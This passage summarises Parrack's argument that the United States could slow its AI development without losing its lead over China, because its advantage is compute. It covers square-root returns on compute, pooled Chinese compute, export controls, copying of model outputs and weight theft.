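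Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute rather than a few months of research. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute gives diminishing returns in research, so Parrack estimates that the American company works only about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' AI is equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumed a square-root rule.

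If that ratio is right, the leading American company could slow to just over half its full speed without its lead shrinking. Two years of work would then take 3.8 years. A complete halt would allow a much shorter delay, because it would use up the current lead.

One objection Parrack considers is that the calculation is less favourable if China combines its companies' compute and the United States does not. If four American companies shared the country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project and, by the square-root rule, would work 1.5 times as fast. They could still slow down, but only to two thirds of full speed. Export controls on chips also matter, because the American advantage shrinks if China can buy or make many more chips.

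Besides using their own compute, Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, and spies might steal model weights or research secrets. Parrack calls the American lead illusory as long as China could take most of it overnight, and thinks a slower pace would allow better security, among other things. In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

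The more Chinese developers rely on copying, the more an American limit would slow them too, at least until they caught up and had to do their own research with less compute. If they already rely mostly on their own research, slowing American companies would slow them less, but better security wouldn't slow them much either, and the American lead would depend almost entirely on compute.
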